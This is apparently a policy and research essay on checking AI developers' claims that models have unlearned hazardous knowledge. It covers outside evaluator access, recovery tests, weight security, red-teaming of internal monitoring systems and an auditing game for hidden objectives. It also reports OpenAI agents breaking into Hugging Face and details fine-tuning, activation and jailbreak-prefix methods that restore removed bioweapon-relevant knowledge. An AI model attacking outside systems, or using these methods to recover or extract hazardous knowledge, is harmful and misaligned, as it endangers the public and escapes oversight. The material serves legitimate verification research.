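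The process improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems and the final version listed 12, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. Anthropic also disclosed more about the differences between its models after METR recommended doing so. Still, METR was mostly judging evidence that Anthropic had gathered. Anthropic's report also excluded the danger that a model might help novices make biological weapons, the area where an unlearning claim would matter most.

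Later reviews covered sabotage by a newer model, behaviour in high-stakes settings, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. None of these subjects requires testing an unlearning claim. But METR did reach an unwelcome conclusion in November, the same month Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR interviewed employees, analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

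Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the company's decision not to disclose what was driving the speedup, partly on the grounds that disclosure could give others a "road map" for going faster. He conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. He also said the review was separate from the new embedded arrangement.

METR has come closest to testing a robustness claim by attacking monitoring systems, which check the AI agents a company uses internally for misbehavior. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both efforts found new weaknesses. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes invite people to break its safeguards and let them report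 that they succeeded. But these systems do not stop a customer from getting instructions for making a virus, and attacking them does not show whether a model still has knowledge that its developer tried to remove.

METR has also tested models before release. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 tested whether the model could speed up AI research, but not whether it follows its intended goals, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, from an exercise with four companies. An evaluator embedded in only one company couldn't compare several developers at once, and a ban on working at two companies at the same time would make such comparisons harder.

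The biology reviews come closer to the knowledge that unlearning would target. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Another outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below one of the company's danger thresholds for these weapons. But the reviewers think more powerful models would need a deeper evaluation. They want assessors to see all the non-public data behind such a decision and to get answers to their questions. That would let assessors check Anthropic's reasoning about what the model can do now, but it wouldn't show what the model could do after fine-tuning.

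When METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4, it concluded that it would need to do its own fine-tuning on the final version of the model before it could reliably judge the risk (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

Closed developers have made hardly any unlearning claims for METR to check, so it would be unfair to count the lack of recovery tests as a refusal by developers. But the list of reviews suggests that developers influence which topics get checked, since METR mostly reviewed risks that Anthropic had decided to write about. This kind of review would probably miss an unlearning claim that appeared only in a launch post and not in the developer's risk report.

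### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. Goyal and colleagues describe the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only the seven questions both sides had agreed on beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public.

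The researchers had planned a two-day visit, but The Indian Express reports that it grew to six days over three trips, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visit, and METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got. But a less experienced team might not have noticed the gaps.

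The researchers investigated why the agents attacked Hugging Face and how they worked together. They tested no robustness or unlearning claims, and could not have done so because they were unable to run the model. This may be tolerable for an incident, since the transcripts record what happened. But an unlearning claim is about what a model would do after someone alters it, and no transcripts of that exist until someone alters the model and runs it.

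### What if the developer changes its mind?

The obvious objection to voluntary access is that a developer can withdraw it. The companies can leave their agreements with CAISI at any time, and CAISI cannot block a release. Anthropic was likewise free to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK's institute.

Outsiders would notice if a developer withdrew access completely, but they are less likely to notice if it offers a week instead of a month, or leaves out the fine-tuning tool. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, argues that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, even if nobody says so. METR and Redwood have admitted to a similar influence, which did not require a threat from OpenAI. They stood by their findings about Hugging Face, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had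 influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of established practice, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He is right about auditing a whole company, but six people would be plenty for one recovery test if they had the computing power and could spare the time from their other work.

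Developers have a reasonable answer to some of this. Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and says that in the long term their funding should come from pooled or government sources. It presents the current terms as a beginning, and they have improved quickly. According to the Reuters investigation, on 5 October Anthropic was still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports, and ten days later it announced that it could not veto METR's. A company that broke such a public commitment would embarrass itself and strengthen the case for a law. The Next Web doubts that the threat of a law has much influence in the United States, where the administration prefers light regulation.

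METR has added its own safeguard by promising to describe the scope, access and limits of its embedded work, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. If Anthropic denied METR a fine-tuning tool, readers could learn that from METR's report. It would be useful to know that nobody had tested the claim, but the report would not get it tested. Under Article 92, the Commission could order the developer to allow the test and fine it for refusing.

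That difference matters most when the developer expects to fail. A company confident in its unlearning has good reason to invite METR to try to undo it, because a failed attempt by a respected evaluator would be good publicity, whereas a company with doubts can leave the test out of the agreed scope and talk about its filters. Voluntary access will therefore tend to produce tests of the stronger claims, and readers who see only the published results may overestimate how well unlearning works.

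A developer could answer this objection without waiting for a law. It could promise now that whenever it announces that a model has lost some dangerous knowledge, it will give an outside evaluator fine-tuning access to both that model and the version from before unlearning within a fixed number of days. It would make this promise before knowing how the test would turn out.

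## Does access to weights change the verdict on a safety claim?

Letting outsiders fine-tune a closed model is worth the trouble only if they would reach a different verdict than they would by only questioning it. There is good evidence that they often would for unlearning claims. In published experiments, most unlearning methods that did well in ordinary tests had hidden the knowledge without removing it. But this evidence comes from small open models, and deeper access matters less for claims about refusals and filters.

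### How much of the knowledge came back?

A recovery test produces three scores on the same questions: the original model's score, the unlearned model's score, and the unlearned model's score after the tester has tried to bring the knowledge back. The recovery fraction combines them:

Recovery fraction = (accuracy after the test − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

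The recovery fraction is the accuracy a test restores divided by the accuracy unlearning removed. Suppose a model answered 70% of questions about dangerous viruses correctly before unlearning and 26% afterwards. A tester then fine-tunes it briefly, and it scores 65%. Unlearning removed 44 points and fine-tuning restored 39, so the recovery fraction is 39/44, or about 89%. A fraction of 0 means the test recovered nothing, and a fraction of 1 means the model is back to its original score.

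The fraction is unreliable when unlearning barely lowered the score. If a score fell only from 45% to 40%, a lucky gain of two points would look like a 40% recovery. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki, Wei and colleagues concentrated on biology questions because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity scores much less. The fraction is also less reliable when the test has few questions. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested on 157 questions in each of two runs and calculated that a score could be off by up to 5.5 points. In the virus example, an error of that size in the final score would change the recovery fraction by 12 or 13 percentage points.

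A model can also beat random guessing on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, where random guessing gets 25%. If fine-tuning taught the model in the virus example this trick, its score would rise from 26% to 46% and its recovery fraction would be 45%, even if it had recovered no knowledge of virology. In the invented Article 92 case, the score of 45% after fine-tuning was hard to judge, and the trick could explain all of it.

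*Deep Ignorance* dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. It also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. A verifier could do the same with little extra work.

### Was the knowledge recovered or newly taught?

Deeb and Roger trained the model on some of the supposedly unlearned facts and tested it on others, so that the training wouldn't teach it the answers to the test. The experts in the Article 92 example used the same control. Deeb and Roger chose facts that are no help in guessing one another. For example, knowing the year of one historical event rarely reveals the year of another.

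If unlearning only taught the model to withhold a type of fact, training it to state some of those facts should weaken that tendency, and it should start stating the others too. If unlearning removed the facts, the model's score on those it wasn't retrained on should stay near chance.

Deeb and Roger also define removal exactly. For example, a model has fully unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 if its weights would not be predictably different had the answer been the other year. This means the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. In practice, they use the score on the second group of facts as a proxy.

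To check that the training facts didn't reveal the test facts, the researchers invented names and birth years, trained a model on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above guessing, so the training had taught it little about the facts it was tested on.

This control suits facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger concede that an ability such as programming would be hard to divide into independent pieces. This limitation matters because Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4.7, the closest a closed developer has come to a removal claim, concerned cyber capabilities. Splitting the facts also doesn't protect against the longest-answer trick, which works equally well on both groups.

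Łucki and colleagues used other controls. They fine-tuned models on text unrelated to the removed knowledge and tried attacks that leave the weights unchanged and so cannot add knowledge to the model.

### What researchers found in 2024

Łucki and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B, a small open model that scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions. They examined a version treated with RMU, then the leading method for unlearning hazardous knowledge. RMU disrupts a model's internal activations on dangerous topics and is designed to leave them unchanged on other topics. The researchers compared RMU with NPO, which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with DPO, which they used for ordinary refusal training.

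They then fine-tuned each model on ten examples from a dataset that did not overlap with the removed knowledge. The recovery fractions below are calculated from the models' scores.

| Treatment | Score after treatment | Score after ten unrelated examples | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO (unlearning) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

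The leading unlearning method was therefore less robust than refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge. NPO was more robust than both but damaged the model's general abilities more. With 1,000 unrelated examples, all three models fully recovered the knowledge.

An attack without fine-tuning gave an even clearer result. The researchers compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find the differences that unlearning had introduced, then cancelled those differences while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. Because the attack did not change the weights, the knowledge must still have been in them.

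Deeb and Roger found much the same in Llama 3 8B, another small open model. They tested three unlearning methods on facts the model had learned in pretraining. After retraining on the first group of facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger get this 88% by dividing one final score by another. It isn't a recovery fraction, because it ignores how low the score fell before retraining. In the virus example, their measure would give 65/70, or 93%, if the retraining left the original model at 70%. A model that had lost everything and guessed at random would still get 25/70, or 36%. The result is still bad for the unlearning methods, but the 88% makes it sound somewhat worse than it is.

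Unlearning worked better on facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. For the invented birthdays, two of the three methods kept Deeb and Roger's measure below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so further training can reverse it. A developer could therefore get an impressive result by testing on invented facts, but it would be little evidence of whether the method removes virology knowledge learned in pretraining.

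A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still calls the work by Łucki and colleagues the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning. It suggests that unlearning is so fragile because standard NPO leaves the weights in a narrow valley, where small changes to them are enough to undo the unlearning. Newer methods try to prevent this by simulating the most damaging small change during training and teaching the model to withstand it.

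### Which verdicts would prompts alone have got wrong?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of testing directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B and saved versions at several strengths of unlearning, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that change only the prompt and six that alter the model's weights or activations.

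The table covers the best version from each unlearning method. The original model scored 70%. The recovery fractions could be off by a few points because they come from the published scores, which Che and colleagues rounded. The last column shows the quality of the model's long answers, for which the original scored 0.78.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Recovered by the best prompt attack | Recovered by the best alteration | Answer quality |
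|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 4% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 18% | 70% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 18% | 84% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 2% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 30% | 102% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 5% | 91% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 2% | 19% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 3% | 85% | 0.78 |

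Suppose a verifier rejects an unlearning claim when it can recover at least half of the accuracy that unlearning removed. All eight methods would pass if the verifier could only prompt the model, but seven would fail if it could alter the model. Any cut-off from 31% to 69% would give the same verdicts.

Tamper attack resistance is the exception, but the model it produced could barely write fluent text, so no developer would sell it. Gradient difference did similar damage. For all six methods that left a usable model, the prompt attacks would have led to the wrong verdict on whether the knowledge was gone.

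If anything, the comparison favors prompt attacks, because some of them used the model's gradients to find effective wording, which a tester with only black-box access could not do.

Che and colleagues did not separate recovered from newly taught knowledge as strictly as Deeb and Roger did. They fine-tuned some models on biology papers, including papers on the removed topics. But each fine-tuning run used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. A model seems unlikely to learn that much biology from scratch in one step.

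These models are all far smaller than frontier models, and the developers of closed models may have better unlearning methods that they haven't published. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because no recovery test on a closed frontier model appears to be public.

### Filtered training data held up much better

Altering a model does not always overturn a good result. *Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without the hazardous biology. It also applied circuit breaking, listed as representation rerouting in the table above, to a model trained on ordinary data.

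In black-box tests, circuit breaking and data filtering looked about equally good, so a verifier who could only send prompts would have had no good reason to prefer either. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did slightly better when the model rated each answer separately.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology, more than ten times as many as the circuit-breaking models. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. A company that fine-tuned a circuit-breaking model for harmless purposes could therefore bring the hazardous knowledge back by accident.

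Deeper access may confirm a claim that a model never learned something, when prompting could only suggest that the claim is true. This helps honest developers, because without fine-tuning the model, a verifier can't distinguish a company that spent money on carefully filtering its training data from one that applied a quick unlearning treatment at the end.

Prompts alone could expose a weakness in the filtered models. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the models could use it. A model that never learned virology may still help someone who gives it the right papers or a search tool. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the passage, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together.

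### Better prompts can overturn a pass too

Black-box testing looks more useful in unlearning research from 2026 than it does in the table above. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests four training-based methods, including RMU and NPO, on the TOFU benchmark. Researchers using TOFU first train a model to memorise facts about invented authors and then try to make it forget them (*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

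The unlearning methods achieved varying degrees of forgetting on the standard measures. But attacks that strategically rephrased the questions still succeeded on average between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% on a model that had unlearned nothing. A skilled tester could have rejected these unlearning claims through an ordinary chat window.

Che and colleagues' prompt attacks recovered much less. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. TOFU uses invented facts and open-ended answers, another language model judges how much information leaked, and the figures come from a test where the model had to forget only 1% of the data. Che and colleagues also looked for one prompt that would work on every question, whereas a tester can rephrase each question separately.

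In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test both approaches on three models and six unlearning methods. They ask questions that require several steps of reasoning, because these may draw out facts that direct questions don't. They also attack the models after unlearning, for example with light further training. They argue that such training can partly restore the knowledge, so testing a model only as the developer supplies it isn't enough.

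Better questions can also expose damage to knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) points out that researchers using WMDP usually check for this with a broad test of general knowledge, which has few questions on microbiology or cybersecurity. A model could lose much of its harmless knowledge of microbiology with little change in its overall score. A developer's claim that unlearning left the rest of the model intact may therefore be wrong, and evaluators can check it without the weights by asking more questions on these subjects.

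Together, these results suggest that a verifier should start with prompts, because prompting takes few resources. If prompts elicit the knowledge the developer says was removed, the claim is false and the verifier doesn't need to fine-tune the model. The dispute over deeper access concerns the models that pass this test.

### Reading the internals and altering them

Casper and colleagues made the general argument for deeper access in a 2024 paper, *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Charnock and colleagues draw on it to argue that auditors with deeper access can uncover hidden abilities and check a company's reported results. They also cite it in support of access through an interface, so one can want more than black-box access and still oppose a right to a copy of the weights.

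A 2025 experiment at Anthropic partly supports the argument. In this "auditing game", teams looked for an objective hidden in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. The result is decent evidence for deep access of some kind, but only weak evidence for access to weights in particular.

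Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically in their simulated audits. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that an auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The clearest result concerned a developer that secretly reports a model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many questions it could ask, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. On average, seeing the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05. These were very small models that sorted inputs into two classes, so the gains may not be the same size for a chatbot, but the reason outputs alone failed is quite general.

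When auditors tried to detect lies by language models, access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised their scores by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with one hidden layer and 100 example conversations scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 of auditors with no hidden layers and 3,000 conversations. Mistral was the only one of the four models for which more conversations could make up for the missing layers.

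The auditors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the scores of two models' auditors fell to about 0.5, and more access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the auditors learned details specific to the lies in their training set. To use such a detector on a new model, a verifier would need to know that it works on the lies that model might tell.

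None of this involved changing a model, but the ability to do so is crucial for checking unlearning claims. Łucki and colleagues read answers directly from the RMU model's intermediate layers. The best layer scored 31.8%, barely above the model's normal score of 29.9%, which is a recovery fraction of about 6%. Cancelling the changes that unlearning had made to the same model's activations restored all of the lost performance. A verifier who could look at the activations but not change them would probably have believed the unlearning claim.

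That makes the absence of fine-tuning from the access clause in the EU's Code of Practice a serious gap.

### Is a fine-tuning interface enough?

Sceptics of weight access can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that testers don't need a copy of the model, because testers can fine-tune it or change its activations through an interface. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access.

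However, the verdict can depend heavily on which fine-tuning settings the interface lets a tester change. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by representation noising, which is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning harder. After trying many combinations of settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester limited to the service's default settings might have concluded that the protection worked.

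The type of fine-tuning also matters. Some methods update every weight, while others use less compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Che and colleagues found that the two types had different effects on different models, and Deeb and Roger note that add-on training can defeat resistance to tampering attacks. Commercial fine-tuning services often offer only a few choices, so a verifier would need more options than the standard product provides.

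*TamperBench* (2026) could help define adequate access. It collects many fine-tuning and tampering attacks in one toolkit, along with standard measures of how harmful and how capable a model is afterwards. A regulator could require an interface to support every attack in such a toolkit. That would be easier to enforce than a general duty to provide adequate access, although a developer would know in advance which attacks to prepare for.

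With an interface like this, the case for a private copy rests mainly on the verifier's independence and not on the recovery experiments.

### What a passed test shows

If a little fine-tuning on unrelated text restores the knowledge a developer claims to have removed, the unlearning claim is false. A failed attempt to recover that knowledge is harder to interpret, because a better attack might succeed.

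This has already happened with RMU. Earlier tests with GCG, an automated method of searching for jailbreaks, had failed to break it. Łucki and colleagues realised that RMU's disruption of the activations was interfering with the search, so they adapted the method. They found text that, when placed before a question, raised the model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, a recovery fraction of 70%.

Deeb and Roger accept that their test could miss hidden knowledge. Each fact in a model might be hidden in a different way, so that training the model to output some would not recover the others. They built a model close to this case, in which some invented birthdays were hidden and the model still output others. Its score on the hidden birthdays had fallen to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test therefore worked in one difficult case, but they are unsure whether it would work in more natural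 ones.

A verifier should therefore report a passed test together with the effort behind it, because "the knowledge is gone" claims too much. The verifier could report, for example, that the recovery fraction stayed below 10% after 10,000 training steps with a given range of settings and data, and another team could try to beat that result. The *Deep Ignorance* attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. An attacker who can steal a frontier model may well have far more computing power, so a test meant to cover that attacker should use a similar amount.

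No model can pass a test if the tester has unlimited resources, because someone with enough virology texts and computing power can teach virology to any capable model, including one that never learned it. A useful test measures how much less text and computing power this takes with the developer's model than with a comparable model that lacks the knowledge.

### Does a closed model need to survive fine-tuning?

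Sceptics have a stronger objection when customers can reach a model only by sending it text. RMU's designers assumed that attackers would have only black-box access, as Łucki and colleagues acknowledge. Ten training examples can undo the model's unlearning, but only if customers can fine-tune it. Deeb and Roger also concede that safety may require only that dangerous information be hard enough to extract.

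They reply that resistance to jailbreaks is difficult to measure directly, and that developers tend to overestimate it. Removing the information would protect against jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues add that builders test structures under heavier loads than they expect in normal use, and that testers can treat fine-tuning as the heavier load.

The results partly support this. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK's AI Security Institute contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. So a model that withstands fine-tuning will probably also withstand new jailbreaks.

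A safeguard can fail when the model is altered yet largely withstand prompt attacks. Representation rerouting lost 91% of its effect when researchers altered the model, but only 5% under the best prompt attack. Rejecting a developer's claim about jailbreaks because of the 91% figure would be unfair. Results from altered models also improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83 in one comparison.

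Deeper access can reveal a weakness that ordinary customers could exploit. Łucki and colleagues needed the model's internals to find the text that defeated RMU, but anyone who had that text could have typed it into a chat window. The danger was smaller than the model's multiple-choice score suggests, since its written answers were often wrong. A filter around a commercial model might also have blocked the strange-looking text.

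The sceptics' argument fails if someone steals the weights, or the developer later publishes them or offers fine-tuning to customers. The *Deep Ignorance* result on Wikipedia text is especially relevant to hosted fine-tuning, because a service that blocks dangerous training data would let harmless Wikipedia articles through.

The verdict therefore depends on the wording of the claim. If a developer says that its model no longer contains the knowledge, a high recovery fraction refutes the claim, regardless of how customers access the model. If the developer says only that customers can't extract the knowledge, the verifier should rely mainly on prompt attacks and treat fine-tuning results as a warning about theft and future jailbreaks. A verifier could publish the recovery fractions from both tests. For representation rerouting, a regulator worried about customers would look at the 5% recovered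 with prompt attacks, while one worried about stolen weights would look at the 91% recovered with fine-tuning.

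## Can outsiders test the weights without raising the risk of theft?

To run a recovery test, an outsider has to fine-tune the model or change its internals. The tester or the tester's computer could give a thief another route to the weights. A law meant to check a model's safeguards might therefore help someone steal the model and remove those safeguards.

The added risk of theft depends mainly on where the weights are during the test. A few careful testers working on the developer's servers probably add little risk, but if a verifier has its own copy, the developer has little control over how well the verifier protects it.

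### What a thief would gain

Developers can't recall a stolen model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, explains that a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to use it freely. The thief might infer the architecture from the weights. The report estimates the computing cost at under half a cent for about 750 words, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

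Filters are programs separate from the model, so a thief would not run them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards inside the model and redistribute it at scale. Unlearning may not help much, since training on ten unrelated examples undid most of the leading method's effect on a small open model.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The LLaMA leak is uncomfortable for supporters of researcher access because Meta had offered the weights only to researchers and others who applied for them.

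Extra copies raise the risk of theft because a thief needs only one. RAND warns that someone can still steal a model from a company with otherwise comprehensive security if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. As an invented example, suppose each site that holds a copy has a 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is 2% with one site and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with ten.

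A regulator would also be an attractive target, because it might hold models from several competing developers. In December 2020, attackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and accessed documents about the COVID-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval. Tlaie and Farrell list ways an AI evaluator's systems could be breached. State hackers could exploit a software flaw that nobody has reported, criminals could trick a tester into revealing a password, or a tester could leave login details somewhere insecure.

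The verifier may also need a version without safeguards, known as a helpful-only model, and a thief who stole it wouldn't have to remove them. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can fine-tune the model and study its filters would also learn how to get around those filters, and that knowledge could help attackers even if the weights never leaked.

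These are good reasons to worry about copies but weaker reasons to keep outsiders away altogether, because the developer's own staff already create most of the same risks. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, says that AI companies sometimes still store weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unfeasible. Six outside testers would be a small addition at a company where hundreds of employees can reach the weights, but a large one at a company that had cut that number to 20.

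Outside testers can also help protect a model from attack. Anthropic credits the American and British government institutes with materially improving the security of its systems. That work concerned Anthropic's safeguards, so it doesn't show that outsiders reduce the risk of theft. But a developer that refuses all outside testing will miss some of its weaknesses.

### RAND's five security levels

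A RAND report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND also defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
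|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
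| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

From the third security level (SL3) upwards, even authorised employees work on the weights only through a restricted interface. A regulator that asks for a private copy is therefore asking for more access than most employees of a well-secured company have. The EU's right to employee-level access, by contrast, fits these levels quite well, because an outsider can use the same restricted tools as the staff.

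RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the top two. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of the SL5 requirements that take years to prepare for, such as new buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

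Under the draft, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals would take place inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network in a single building. Testers could run a recovery test there, but the developer would have to test and sign all code before it entered, and data from outside would go through automated screening and human review. The developer would therefore see the testers' attack code and virology training set in advance, which the Commission's rules on logging try to prevent. An independent reviewer whom both sides trusted could do the screening instead.

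### The Code of Practice's security rules

The EU's Code of Practice has each developer set its own "Security Goal" instead of requiring a particular RAND level. In the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the goal names the attackers the developer intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The developer must then explain to the AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they match relevant guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance.

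The Code's appendix on security lists specific measures for unreleased weights. The developer must:

- keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights
- set up alerts for copying to devices it doesn't manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- authorise each person and program that uses them, and review the list at least every six months
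- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting how fast they can send out data.

A developer can replace one of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change.

According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Code's rules on insiders include background checks. The checks apply to employees and contractors who can read or alter unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that ability, or who could reach the systems that control access. An evaluator hired by the developer would probably count as a contractor. A Commission official would not, although EU law imposes its own duties of confidentiality on the Commission's experts. If the Commission ordered a developer to hand over a copy of the weights, the developer's background checks would not cover the Commission staff who handled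 it.

Under the Code, developers are also expected to consider the security risks of giving evaluators deeper access and to protect the evaluation accordingly. This is better read as a reason to choose a safer way to provide what the test needs, much as a platform under the Digital Services Act must propose another means of access when it objects to a request. A developer could, however, use it as an excuse to refuse access.

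The security rules exempt any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, so a verifier could reasonably hold a copy. A regulator could use an older closed model to train its staff and check whether the developer's unlearning method works, before testing the developer's best model under tighter security.

### Five ways to arrange a test

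The table compares the main arrangements for a recovery test on a frontier model.

| Arrangement | Which tests remain possible | What can leak | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier holds a copy | All of them, with any kind of fine-tuning | The whole model | The developer trusts the verifier's staff and security |
| Testers work at the developer's site | Fine-tuning and changes to internals, with the tools available there | Know-how that testers see or hear; the weights if they can copy files | The developer trusts its visitors, and they trust its machines |
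| Testers use an interface that exposes internals | Fine-tuning and work on activations, as far as the interface allows | Login details and parts of the design; the weights if the interface has a serious flaw | The developer trusts remote users, and they trust that the right model is behind the interface |
| The test runs in a secure enclave | In principle all of them; fine-tuning at frontier scale is unproven | Little by design, but hardware flaws could expose the weights | Both sides trust the chip maker and the enclave's software |
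| The developer runs tests that the verifier submits | Any test the developer agrees to run, including fine-tuning | The verifier's questions and training data | The verifier trusts the developer for almost everything |

A private copy gives the verifier the most freedom, but it requires an expensive computer. Fully fine-tuning a model commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the training software stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights themselves. A model with one trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, which is more than 80 chips with 192 gigabytes each. Few regulators own that much hardware. Most would have to rent it from a cloud company, which would give thieves another place to attack.

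Tlaie and Farrell prefer testing at the developer's site because the developer keeps full control of the weights. But in 2025 they called this "currently unfeasible" as a general system, mainly because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body exists to settle such disputes. They thought voluntary visits could work in the meantime, and the work of METR's six researchers at Anthropic suggests they were right.

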